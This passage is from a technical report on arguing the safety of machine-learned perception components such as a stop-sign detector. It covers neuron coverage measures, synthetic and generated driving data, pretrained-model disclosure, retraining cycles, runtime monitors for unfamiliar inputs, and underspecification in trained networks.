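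In 2020, Yan and colleagues studied whether higher coverage makes training data better, and Yang and colleagues repeated and extended their work on four image datasets. They altered training images by methods such as rotation and blurring, and kept the images that the network misclassified and that also raised coverage. They added these to the training data in stages, so each set contained the previous one and had at least as much coverage. No quality measure improved steadily across networks retrained on successive sets, although steady improvement would be expected if coverage made for better data.

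Yang and colleagues then retrained networks on misclassified images that raised coverage and on misclassified images that didn't. The two groups of networks showed no significant difference on any of eleven quality measures, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. The images that raised coverage could still be modestly more useful, particularly on the two measures with p-values of 0.079, but a developer has no evidence of this to put in a safety case.

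In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019; not the team behind the reliability model described earlier) trained 25 networks and retrained each on adversarial examples from three attacks, which gave them 100 networks in total. They compared eight coverage measures with two estimates of robustness, meaning how large an alteration each network could withstand. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with one estimate, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with the other.

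These correlations are less relevant to test data than they seem, because Dong and colleagues gave every network for a task the same test images. They were comparing networks, whereas a safety case needs to compare different test sets on one network. In a second analysis, closer to what a safety case needs, they tested whether adversarial examples that raised coverage more also made the retrained network more robust. They found no positive correlation for any of the eight measures.

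They also found that most of the coverage measures rise and fall together, with boundary coverage the main exception. High scores on five of them therefore don't give an assessor five independent pieces of evidence.

Dong and colleagues explain the weak results by citing Li and colleagues, who found that same year that adversarial examples are spread throughout the regions into which coverage measures divide a network's outputs. If so, one correct answer in a region is little evidence that the network will handle the next input there correctly, a weakness shared by grids of operating conditions.

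### Adversarial images and ordinary failures

All of these experiments rely heavily on adversarial examples, either as the faults to find or as the test of whether a network improved. A stop-sign detector will mostly fail because of things like fog, a branch or a sign that somebody has turned round, rather than because an attacker has worked out which pixels to change. Kim and colleagues note that coverage research has done little or nothing to evaluate ordinary inputs that a network gets wrong.

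The negative results therefore don't rule out a link between coverage and ordinary failures. But early evidence for the finer measures doesn't establish one, because it also came from adversarial examples. According to Harel-Canada and colleagues, the researchers who proposed *k*-multisection and boundary coverage supported these measures by showing that adding adversarial examples tended to raise the scores.

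A more useful experiment would draw thousands of test sets of the same size from a large collection of labelled road photographs, then compare each set's neuron coverage with the number of different kinds of failure it revealed. If the sizes varied, larger sets would both cover more neurons and reveal more failures, so the two would correlate even if coverage itself did nothing to reveal failures.

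Kim and colleagues suggest another approach, planting faults in networks. They made 101 faulty versions of a network by imitating common developer mistakes and counted how many each test set detected. The ordinary test images detected 44, and the same images with adversarial alterations too weak to change the network's predictions detected 46. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that a test set altered in this way must be weaker, so the result is a counterexample, though a difference of two faults is small. The method seems promising because a planted fault can resemble the mistakes developers actually make.

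### Scores that depend on the order of the tests

NLC avoids the arbitrary threshold, but it loses a property that people take for granted in a coverage measure, which is that adding a test never lowers the score. Kim and colleagues show this with a single neuron. Two test inputs give outputs of +10 and −10, so the mean is 0 and the variance is

(10² + 10²) / 2 = 100

Two more inputs give outputs of +5 and −5. The variance of all four is

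(10² + 10² + 5² + 5²) / 4 = 62.5

The larger test set includes every test in the smaller one but scores 37.5% less. A developer who wanted a high score would delete the two extra tests, even if they showed stop signs that the detector barely recognised.

Yuan and colleagues solve this by updating the score only when a new input raises it and ignoring the input otherwise. The same test set can then get different scores depending on the order of its inputs. If the inputs with outputs of +10 and −10 come first, the score reaches 100 and the other two are ignored. If +5 and −5 come first, the score starts at 25 and ends at 62.5 after the other two arrive.

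The effect is smaller with real images, but a team that narrowly missed a required score could still pass by shuffling its files. Kim and colleagues shuffled two standard test sets 20 times and recalculated NLC for three networks. The lowest score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and between 7.46% and 10.42% below it for ImageNet. Neuron coverage with a fixed threshold doesn't depend on the order of the images, because a neuron stays covered once any image has covered it.

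NLC also has no maximum, so developers can't tell from a score of 3.1 how much testing remains. NLC adds up scores from every layer, but the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in all of Kim and colleagues' experiments.

The sum of covariances can even be higher for a test set that explores fewer combinations of neuron outputs. Suppose a layer has two neurons, each with a variance of 1. In one test set their outputs are unrelated, so the layer scores (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. In another, the second neuron's output always equals the first's, so the test set explores far fewer combinations, but the layer scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.

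Kim and colleagues propose replacing the sum with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume that the outputs spread over. The determinants for these two test sets are 1 and 0, which ranks them correctly. They accept that this change would not solve the more basic problems.

### Using coverage to search for failures

Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, surveyed 89 papers published between October 2017 and April 2025. They found that researchers use coverage to measure whether a test set is adequate, to generate new test inputs, and to choose which existing inputs to label. They list the relationship between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open challenge.

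A coverage measure has to meet fewer requirements when it is used to search for failures. If a coverage-guided search produces a realistic image of a stop sign that the detector misses, the failure is real even if the coverage measure is poor, and the safety case can cite the image without mentioning coverage. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC could be useful for this purpose, and they consider Yuan and colleagues' experiment on generating inputs properly designed.

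It is less clear whether coverage is a good guide. DeepXplore found fewer disagreements with its coverage term than without it. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, networks misclassified significantly fewer of the images from a coverage-guided tool than of those from ordinary adversarial attacks (p < 0.001).

The coverage-guided tool found different failures from the adversarial attacks. Retraining on the attacks made the networks less accurate on the tool's images (p = 0.024). Yang and colleagues checked whether the difference arose because the tool can rotate and blur images, which the attacks can't do, but the failures were still hard to repair when the tool could change only pixel values. Researchers would need to run the same tool without coverage guidance to find out whether the guidance explains the difference.

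Developers could save a lot of money by using neuron coverage to choose which images to label. A company with a million unlabelled frames might label the 10,000 that raise coverage most, and it would probably avoid paying to label hundreds of near-identical pictures of one junction. But those 10,000 would not be a random sample, so the company couldn't use them to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

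Supporters of neuron coverage can also fairly point out that code coverage has the same weakness. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite research that found no strong link between code coverage and the number of faults that tests detect, yet the aviation industry still requires it. But the comparison is limited, because aircraft engineers use code coverage mainly to find code that doesn't trace to any requirement, and neuron coverage has no equivalent use.

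### Measuring the inputs instead

If neurons are hard to interpret, developers could instead measure the variety of the test images directly. Methods that do this are called "black-box" because they don't require access to the network's internals. One group measures diversity, or how much the images in a set differ from one another.

The answer depends on what counts as a difference. Kim and colleagues describe three options: comparing images pixel by pixel, comparing short numerical summaries that a separate network has learned, and comparing the outputs of the tested network's own neurons, which is no longer a black-box method. The results can differ sharply. An adversarial example, for instance, looks almost identical to the original image but can produce very different neuron outputs.

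One of their experiments illustrates the risk of relying on the network's own neurons. They took 100 random images from the CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 and made copies with random noise until they had 10,000 again. The distribution of neuron outputs for the copies diverged from that for the original 10,000 by about 0.00006, compared with 0.011 when all 100 images came from a single cluster of similar ones.

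Kim and colleagues conclude that a set of noisy copies isn't necessarily less diverse than the original. For a safety case, the more natural conclusion is that the measure leaves out something important. Developers learn little about other stop signs from a hundred noisy copies of one, and those copies would count as little more than one test in the statistical limits on failure rates.

Measures based on learned summaries can also reach a full score with very few images. Kim and colleagues grouped the CIFAR-10 test images by such summaries and found 40 clusters, so 40 images were enough to represent every cluster. Even if those 40 were a random sample and the network classified them all correctly, developers could claim with 95% confidence only that its failure rate was below about 7%.

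Input distribution coverage, which Dola and colleagues published in 2023, applies combinatorial testing to features that a neural network learns from images. The network, a variational autoencoder, compresses each image into a few numbers, one for each feature. Testers divide each feature's range into intervals and count how many combinations of intervals the test set includes, just as they would count combinations of rain and fog. With eight features and four intervals each, there are 28 pairs of features, and each has 16 pairs of intervals, which makes 448 pairs of intervals to cover.

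Kim and colleagues report that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection and adds information that the neuron-based measures lack. That makes it one of the more promising replacements for neuron coverage. Developers can also calculate it before training a model, although it then can't reflect any particular model's weaknesses.

The main drawback of this measure in a safety case is that its features are unlabelled. A safety engineer can argue about whether heavy rain with heavy fog is possible in the ODD, but not about whether feature 3 can be low when feature 7 is high. An empty combination might be an important gap in the data, or it might describe an image that could never exist. To find out, developers would have to generate example images for the empty combinations and ask people what the images show.

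### A requirement that the data never contained

Suppose researchers solved all these problems and produced a structural measure that listed every distinct pattern of activity inside a network. Even if a test set exercised every pattern and the network passed every test, developers could still have missed a requirement, because the list describes what the network learned rather than what it should have learned.

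The same is true of ordinary software. If nobody wrote the part of a brake controller that accounts for a trailer, tests can still reach 100% code coverage, because the missing code isn't counted. Aircraft engineers partly guard against this by starting from written requirements, but a learned component often lacks a complete set.

A detector trained for the UK road-sign example, whose requirements left out snow, might produce the same pattern of neuron activity for a snow-covered stop sign as for a plain white noticeboard. The test set contains noticeboards, and the detector correctly reports that they aren't stop signs, so it passes the test and the pattern counts as covered. Adding the snow-covered sign would expose a dangerous failure without raising coverage, so developers who chose images by coverage would have no reason to include it.

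Learned features can have the same weakness. An autoencoder trained on images without snow has not been trained to represent it, and may encode a sign buried in snow as another pale rectangle.

Boundary coverage and surprise adequacy have a better chance of revealing gaps in the training data, because they compare each input with that data. If a snowy image produces neuron outputs unlike any from training, its high surprise score could prompt an engineer to investigate why the training data contain nothing similar. But the engineer can calculate that score only after someone has collected a snowy image.

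## Synthetic, inherited and continually collected data

A team that has no images of snow-covered signs could generate some, start from a network that another company trained on snow, or wait for its own cars to record some when it snows. Each option breaks part of the assumption behind the data arguments so far, that developers collect their data once, in the place of use, to meet requirements they have already written. A generated image doesn't come from the place of use. The other company collected its images for its own purposes and may not show them to anyone. A fleet that sends back images every week never finishes collecting, so the dataset described in the safety case soon differs from the one used to train the current detector.

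### Training on synthetic images

Synthetic data are easier to justify for training than for testing. A synthetic image of heavy rain doesn't have to look realistic if training on it makes a detector better in real rain, and developers can measure that improvement with real test images.

In *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier studies usually trained a detector on generated video and then on real video, but compared it with a detector that had half as much training, all on real video. To make the comparison fair, Zeng, Wu and colleagues gave both detectors the same amount of training. Scores are mean average precision, out of 100, on the nuScenes driving data.

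| Training data | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | Standard | 34.5 |
| Real plus 420 samples from Dream4Drive | Standard | 36.1 |
| Real only | Double | 38.4 |
| Real plus video from five earlier generators | Double | 35.4 to 38.1 |
| Real plus 420 samples from Dream4Drive | Double | 38.7 |

None of the earlier generators beat real data alone. Dream4Drive, Zeng and colleagues' own method, inserts 3D models of objects into real videos, so each added object's position is already known. Its advantage over real data alone shrinks from 1.6 points to 0.3 with twice the training, and the remaining difference could be chance variation between training runs.

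These averages also cover ordinary traffic, whereas developers usually generate data for rare conditions. In the UK road-sign example, the team added synthetic images of heavy rain because it had too few real ones. It should train on the synthetic images and keep the few real ones for testing, because otherwise it can't tell whether the synthetic images helped.

Synthetic data rarely work well alone. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) reports that detectors for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full frames, did poorly on real recordings when trained only on data from the CARLA driving simulator. Performance rose almost linearly with the share of real data in the training set. The gap between simulated and real data may differ for other sensors and networks. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to systems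 that learn by trial and error, but leaves the evidence needed for training in simulation to future work.

### When a synthetic image can fill an empty cell

A synthetic test image has to be realistic for a pass to be good evidence. Paterson and colleagues allow altered images in the verification data where real ones are unobtainable. In their example, they add increasing amounts of artificial fog to test images, and the detector falls below its target at a fog level of 0.5. They argue that the detector is robust enough if normal operation never involves thicker fog. But the argument also needs evidence of how many metres of visibility a level of 0.5 corresponds to. Real fog also hides distant signs more than near ones, and a filter that whitened the whole image evenly would not reproduce this.

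Waabi, a self-driving vehicle company, defines a simulator as realistic if the system drives in it as it would in the same situation on a real road. A simulator can look real to a person without meeting this definition. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of simulators built from generative models, lists a benchmark whose main finding was that visual quality isn't the same as task success. Measures that compare the appearance of two datasets, such as the one proposed in *A Style-Based Profiling Framework for Quantifying the Synthetic-to-Real Gap* (2025), can therefore indicate a problem but can't show that a detector will fail on the same signs in both.

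Paired tests are better evidence. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, take situations that a vehicle met in real tests, replay them in simulation and measure how closely the two results agree. They then simulate many more recorded situations and use the results to sharpen the estimate from the real tests. With *n* paired tests, *k* extra simulated tests and a correlation of ρ between real and simulated results, the variance of the estimate is

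(1/*n*) × (1 − ρ² × *k* / (*k* + *n*)) × (variance of one real result)

For 100 paired tests and 9,900 extra simulations, this gives:

| Correlation | Equivalent number of real tests |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.9 | 505 |

Even with a correlation of 0.9, unlimited simulation would be worth at most about 526 real tests, so a developer who counted all 10,000 simulated results as real ones would greatly overstate the evidence.

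The method estimates average performance, and Luo and colleagues leave rare failures to other techniques. If the detector passes all 100 real tests, the real results don't vary, so a team can't calculate their correlation with the simulated results. For a cell with no real tests, a team can at best compare real and simulated results in neighbouring cells, such as heavy rain without fog and fog without rain, and argue that the agreement extends to heavy rain with fog. That argument is reasonable if the simulator reproduced the detector's failures as well as its successes. The safety case should still mark the cell as synthetic and leave it out of any statistical limit on the failure rate.

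Abbaspour and colleagues are less cautious. They suggest generating scenes with dangerous shadows and adding them to the test set, which they say provides "objective evidence" that the system meets its safety requirements in extreme conditions. Unless the generated shadows are compared with real ones, a pass mainly shows that the system can handle the simulator's shadows. A failure is more useful because engineers can look for the same situation on a real road.

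### Generative world models

The newest simulators are generative world models, networks that produce video of how a scene would unfold in response to the car's actions. *GAIA-2* (2025), a report from the British company Wayve, presents its model as a way to rely less on expensive real-world collection. Waymo (2026) announced a model that generates both camera images and lidar, the laser measurements its cars use to judge distance. The scenes in the announcement include a tornado, an elephant and snow on the Golden Gate Bridge.

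Waymo built the model on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general world model, so that it could simulate things its cars had never encountered. A generator trained only on a company's own recordings may lack the same conditions that are missing from the detector's training data. Using Genie 3 addresses this weakness but makes the results harder to check. Genie 3 learned from ordinary video, which contains no lidar, so Waymo's model has to infer what lidar would record from an elephant. Waymo calls the simulations "a more rigorous safety benchmark", but its announcement includes no measurements of how well they match reality. An inexpensive first check would be to compare a simulated elephant with a lidar recording of a real one, taken from a parked car.

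Waymo's model can also convert dashcam footage into simulated sensor data. The use of this data would be easier to support in a safety case, because engineers could record the same drive with a dashcam and Waymo's own sensors, then compare the detector's results on the converted and real data.

Wayve makes a stronger claim for its next model, GAIA-3. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the company says that in early studies simulated tests closely matched real driving and the share of synthetic tests it rejected fell fivefold. An assessor would need to know the correlation, the number of paired tests and whether the match holds in unusual conditions. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that world models often get much worse under distribution shift and that claims about how well they generalise often rest on indirect measures.

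### Pretrained models and their undisclosed data

Developers often start with a pretrained model, one already trained on a large collection of data, and adapt it with their own. In an example from Paterson and colleagues, the team starts the stop-sign detector from a network that an autonomous truck used, reasoning that the scenes are similar enough to speed up learning without compromising safety. The team records this reason in the model development log. None of the five data requirements applies to the images used to train the truck's network, although those images helped shape the detector. If the people who labelled them left out hand-held signs, the detector could start with a tendency to ignore such signs.

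The team could ask the truck's makers for their data, but users of large general models usually can't see the training data. Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with "traditional ML components" such as image classifiers, not with generative models such as large language models.

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scores 41 language-model releases against 24 criteria to examine what providers disclose about pretraining. Open-weight releases let users download the model but include little information about how the provider made it, while open-source releases also include training code and extensive information about the data.

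| | Open-weight (27) | Open-source (14) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 24 | 5.19 | 16.07 |
| Size of the training data | 23 | 14 |
| Enough information to replicate the data | 0 | 14 |
| Mix of subject areas in the data | 0 | 3 |
| Overlap between training and test data | 0 | 0 |

Part of the gap follows from how Islam and Zaman defined the groups. The last row matters most for testing, because overlap can inflate a model's score. Some providers reported overlap with selected tests, but none did so for all the relevant ones.

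Newer releases don't reliably disclose more. Scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between successive releases and rose in six. Meta's first Llama model came with a list of named data sources and their proportions, but later reports had no equivalent. A developer who cites a provider's documentation therefore has to check it again for every version. Islam and Zaman want providers to state what has changed and which earlier information still applies.

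Disclosure alone wouldn't show that the data suit a stop-sign detector. Abbaspour and colleagues mention membership inference, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a particular example. This could reveal test images that were in the training data, but a negative result is only weak evidence that they weren't. A simpler safeguard is to record the verification images after the provider has finished training, because the model can't have seen them. The data argument then includes no claim about the training data and relies much more on the verification data.

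### Labels from other models

Pretrained models also label data. Abbaspour and colleagues describe one set of models that marks objects in recordings and another that checks the labels for errors. They cite work in which such tools cut manual labelling by up to 36% with almost no loss of accuracy.

The labelling model, the checking model and the detector may all make the same mistakes. Suppose the labelling model misses 1% of stop signs, and half of the missed signs are hand-held. If the checker catches 90% of all the misses, 0.1% of signs remain unlabelled. If it catches 90% of the ordinary signs that were missed but none of the hand-held ones, 0.55% remain unlabelled. A test set labelled in the same way would hide the problem, as it would with human labellers' omissions.

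Using models from different companies may not help, since they could have trained on many of the same images. People should label at least a random sample of the verification data without seeing any model's answer. Model-made labels are a smaller risk in the development data if the verification labels are good enough to reveal any resulting faults in the trained model.

### What each retraining cycle reopens

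Once cars are on the road, developers can collect failures and learn from them. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a loop in which software flags a likely error, labellers correct it, and engineers retrain the model and send it back to the cars. By early 2026, Tesla had collected more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving for its version of this loop. Waymo uses a separate "Critic" model to flag poor driving in over 100 million driverless miles.

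Reis and colleagues list several triggers for saving a recording, including sudden changes in sensor readings, an object of interest, and disagreement in "shadow mode", where software runs in the background without controlling the car. Triggers can only catch failures that leave some trace. If a driverless car misses a hand-held sign and nothing happens, there may be nothing to flag, whereas a human supervisor would probably brake and so leave a trace. Flagged recordings also don't show how often the detector fails, so developers need to save a random sample as well.

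Each cycle can reopen several parts of the safety case:

| Change | What developers have to check again |
|---|---|
| New recordings in the development data | Balance, and whether the test data show the same junctions |
| New labels | Accuracy, and consistency with the old labelling rules |
| A condition nobody had listed | The ODD, the data requirements and claim G3.2 |
| A retrained network | All the verification results, including those for conditions it used to handle well |
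| An updated component in the car | Integration with the car's hardware and software |

In Paterson and colleagues' process, a team repeats the deployment stage for every update and can also return to the first stage because of experience in use. They mention a prostate cancer system that classified a sample correctly but marked too little of the tissue, a hazard the designers had missed and that clinical use revealed.

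Repeating the whole approval process for every update would be slow. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, sets out the data, retraining methods and tests it will use, and assesses the risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without submitting a new application.

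A sepsis model's plan might allow yearly retraining on recent patients, provided the new version catches at least 80% of cases in fresh data from each of four hospitals. The FDA would review the requirements once, and the manufacturer would produce new evidence each year. Changing the definition of sepsis would need separate approval unless the plan covered it.

The plan should compare each version with a fixed standard as well as with its predecessor. If each update is allowed to miss up to 0.5 percentage points more cases than the last, ten updates could raise the miss rate by five points while each passes the comparison with its predecessor. A more basic limitation is that manufacturers can plan only for changes they foresee, and much of the value of collecting data from a deployed fleet comes from unforeseen conditions.

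### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

If developers can't collect data on every condition in advance, they could have the car detect unfamiliar inputs and slow down or hand over control. This runtime monitor would replace the claim "the data contain every condition that matters" with "the car detects conditions missing from the data." Abbaspour and colleagues list three signals the monitor could use without labels: the distance between current inputs and the training data, a fall in the model's confidence in its answers, and the output of a separate detector for unusual inputs.

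The second claim is easier to support in one respect, because the monitor doesn't need to know the right answer. But even a monitor with a good detection rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 0.12% of the stop signs a car passes are of a new kind, as in the earlier estimate, and a monitor flags 95% of those and 5% of familiar signs. A car that passes 40 stop signs a day would have about two false alarms a day and one correct alarm about every three weeks. If the car braked at every alarm, the monitor could cause more accidents than it prevented.

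A model can handle an unfamiliar input correctly. For example, SMIRK's anomaly detector sometimes rejected the construction worker after the pedestrian network had correctly found him. An anomaly detector could also accept hand-held signs that the model misses, because the signs appear in the training images even though the labellers skipped them.

The main objection is that the monitor needs its own data argument. Developers need data to define what is familiar, to set the alarm threshold and to measure the share of unfamiliar inputs the monitor catches. That share depends heavily on the test inputs they choose. For example, a monitor might flag almost every photograph of a kitchen but still accept a snow-covered sign as a white noticeboard. Paterson and colleagues add that monitors have to match the description of the operating environment, which makes a complete description even more important.

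Developers can still claim credit for a monitor in the conditions where they have tested it, and use its alarms in other conditions to decide which recordings to label next. If the monitor uses the detector's confidence or internal features, retraining the detector can change which inputs the monitor flags, so developers have to set the threshold and measure the detection rate again after each update.

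## Whether data can be shown to encode the intended behaviour

Simulators, pretrained networks and fleets of cars can all supply more examples. The safety case still has to explain why a detector trained on those examples would do what its developers intend. A full explanation needs four premises:

1. The intended behaviour is determinate, so there is an answer the developers want for every input that matters to safety.
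2. The data requirements capture that behaviour.
3. The data meet the requirements.
4. A learner given such data acquires the intended behaviour rather than another behaviour that fits the data equally well.

If all four premises are true, the detector behaves as intended. If one is false, the detector may still work, but the data argument doesn't explain why. AMLAS's claim G3.2 covers premise 2 and a very weak form of premise 4, because the claim is only that developers could build a suitable model from the data.

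Most of the evidence developers collect supports premise 3. When they count images of fog, recheck labels or compare the scanners at two hospitals, they are checking data against an existing requirement. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) uses AMLAS's patterns for an automated parking system. Its argument that the data are appropriate rests on correct labels, representativeness and coverage. A team could establish all three before training a network, so they can't be evidence of what the network learned. Test results measure the trained network, but only on inputs like those in the test.

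### Intentions that form case by case

Suppose a poster at a bus stop shows a life-size photograph of a stop sign. The developers told their labellers to mark every stop sign and never considered posters. They would probably want the car to ignore the poster, so they add a rule that printed pictures of signs don't count.

If a storm knocks down a stop sign at a junction and the council tapes up a printed one until it can replace it, a self-driving car should stop for the printed sign. It shouldn't stop for metal stop signs on a lorry taking them to a depot, even if one faces the traffic behind. The intended behaviour seems to depend on whether somebody with authority put the sign there for drivers in the car's lane. The developers may not have realised this until they saw these cases, and a camera image often won't show who put the sign there or for whom.

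*Safe AI* (2022) lists this kind of judgement among the causes of "semantic gaps", which are differences between the functions people intend and those they specify. When a machine takes over a driver's decisions, developers have to specify what drivers used to settle by intuition or ethical judgement. The other causes are the complexity and unpredictability of the surroundings and of the system itself.

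Most of the intention is still clear despite these cases, since almost everyone agrees about almost every stop sign. Developers need a settled answer only where a wrong one could do harm. They can also make premise 1 true for posters by deciding what the car should do. Because they decide this after people have labelled the images, they then have to find the old images with posters and check their labels. They could instead have the detector report every sign-like object and another component decide which ones apply. That would change the detector's intended behaviour but not the car's.

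### Checking a list against an unwritten intention

Data requirements name features that people can list, such as rain, distance and damage. To confirm the list is complete, developers would have to compare it with a full account of the intended behaviour. They are using machine learning because they don't have one, so the check appears circular.

The comparison isn't circular, because people can judge a case without knowing a rule for it, so they can check the list against more than a written specification. Salay and Czarnecki observe that someone inspecting a pedestrian classifier could spot bad logic without a specification, because everyone is an expert at recognising pedestrians. Similarly, an engineer who sees the taped-up sign knows that the car should stop, and can then notice that the requirements omit temporary signs. Engineers validate requirements for conventional software in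 the same way.

Validation of this kind can expose a gap but can't show that no gaps remain. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) warns that a safety function can act as specified and still be unsafe in an unforeseen edge case. Its example is a mobile robot in an open work yard, among cyclists and other moving objects.

According to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), developers usually close the gaps they find by adding functions, such as one that detects sirens, identifies their direction and distinguishes real ones from fakes. Each addition makes the system more complex, which the review argues reduces the flexibility needed for cases nobody has encountered. The siren function also raises the problem with premise 1 again, since somebody has to decide what counts as a fake.

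The best cases for checking a list come from outside the team that wrote it. In October 2026, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposed using foundation models (large general-purpose models) to draft candidate requirements. Safety requirements are scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and people's unstated expectations. Engineers would test the drafts with consistency checks, empirical evidence and human review. This could quickly catch an omission like snow, which many documents mention. However, the proposal is a research agenda rather than a tested method, and unstated expectations will be the hardest for a model to find.

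### Why the same data fit many behaviours

Premise 4 can fail even if the other three hold. Suppose ten yes/no features described everything relevant about an image, such as whether it is dark and whether the shape has eight sides, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible descriptions. A training set with the right yes/no answer for 1,000 of them leaves 24 unlabelled. There are 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) functions that agree with all 1,000 answers, and only one of them is also right about the other 24.

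*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could classify these images by at least three rules, using shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). The network did well on new images with the same pattern. When location no longer indicated the correct label, it did no better than guessing, so it had learned the location rule.

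Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut. It works on test data from the same distribution as the training data and fails on data that differ systematically. Their real-world examples include the pneumonia models that could recognise hospitals and networks that identify cows by the grass around them. Geirhos and colleagues argue that collecting far more data doesn't solve the problem, because large real-world datasets still contain many shortcuts.

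*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways a shortcut can arise. In the first case, the shortcut improves the score. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they thought were cancerous, and a network that used the marks could do better on those images than one that used only the skin. The data then favour the wrong rule, so premise 2 or 3 fails. In the second, the intended rule would score just as well as the shortcut, but nothing in training favours it. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, and it is a direct failure of premise 4.

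Underspecification doesn't require a neural network. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic and fitted a model of exactly the right form to its early stages. The model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days *D* for which a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, so the early data reveal only that difference. Values of β = 1.3 and *D* = 1 give a growth rate of 0.3 a day, and so do β = 0.35 and *D* = 20. If nearly everyone is susceptible at the start, the largest share of people infected at once is

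1 − (1 + ln(β*D*)) / (β*D*)

which is 3% for the first pair of values and 58% for the second. Data from later in the epidemic would distinguish them, but by then the forecast would be of little use.

### Fifty networks from one training set

D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same problem in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They also tested 30 versions of BiT, a larger network. These started from a single copy already trained on about 300 million images, and differed only in the final stage of training.

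The table gives the average accuracy of each group, with the standard deviation across its networks in brackets. The altered photographs are the most severely altered ones in a standard test set. ObjectNet is a separate collection that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
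| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50s scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but their scores on pixelated ones varied more than 20 times as much. Chance errors on 50,000 images would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.2 percentage points. A network's score on ordinary photographs also did not predict its score on the altered ones, since none of the correlations differed clearly from zero.

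The same data argument would apply to all 50 networks, because they were trained on the same images and labels. If a safety requirement were set at 20% accuracy on pixelated photographs, roughly half of the networks would meet it. An argument about the data alone therefore can't show that any particular network meets the requirement.

However, the random seed explains only a small part of the failure. Pixelation lowered the ResNet-50s' accuracy by 56 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points between networks. None of the 50 networks came close to recognising pixelated objects as well as ordinary ones, so something in their shared data or design led them to rely on details that pixelation destroys. Retraining with another seed and picking the best network would recover very little of the lost accuracy.

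In a medical experiment from the same paper that is closer to a real safety case, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, again varying only the seed in the final stage of training. The models' AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set (*p* = 0.007), although there were only 287 such images. Two of the models were similarly calibrated on each of the four familiar cameras, but their calibration clearly differed on the new one. A clinic that bought the new camera couldn't have used the standard test results to choose between the models.

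Larger models do better on average, but their performance still varies from one trained version to another. BiT did much better than ResNet-50 on every test, yet its networks differed more from each other on images with altered contrast. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters. All of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5% at working out whom a pronoun refers to. But the correlation between a version's gender associations for occupations and the share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Both models are small by the standards of 2026, so these results are only weak evidence about the largest current models.

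### Writing down part of the specification

Developers who can't write a full specification can often write part of one. Salay and Czarnecki want them to write the strongest partial specification they can, alongside the data requirements. A complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input, while a partial one may allow several. They describe three useful kinds of statement:

- A sufficient condition guarantees membership of a class. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is very probably a pedestrian.
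- A necessary condition rules things out. An object 8 feet tall or more is very probably not a pedestrian.
- An invariant is a change to the input that shouldn't change the output. If *g* moves a pedestrian to another part of the image, then F(*g*(*x*)) = F(*x*) for every image *x*.

Such statements apply to cases that the data don't include. In the ten-feature example, if the developers know that darkness should make no difference to the answer, each of the 24 open descriptions has the same answer as a twin that differs only in the light. If the 24 are scattered at random, the training set will contain nearly all the twins, and on average fewer than one description will remain open. Real gaps are rarely random. If the 24 consist of 12 combinations of the other nine features, each missing both by day and at night, every twin is missing too, and the rule doesn't determine any of the 24 answers.

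A partial specification can still allow many errors. A detector that always answers "no" satisfies every invariant and every necessary condition, so developers also need sufficient conditions, which are the hardest to get right. A shop mannequin has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, so Salay and Czarnecki suggest a further rule that a pedestrian can't be in a shop window. Necessary conditions can also be wrong. For example, a minimum size based on the signs at junctions could reject the smaller signs that road workers hold.

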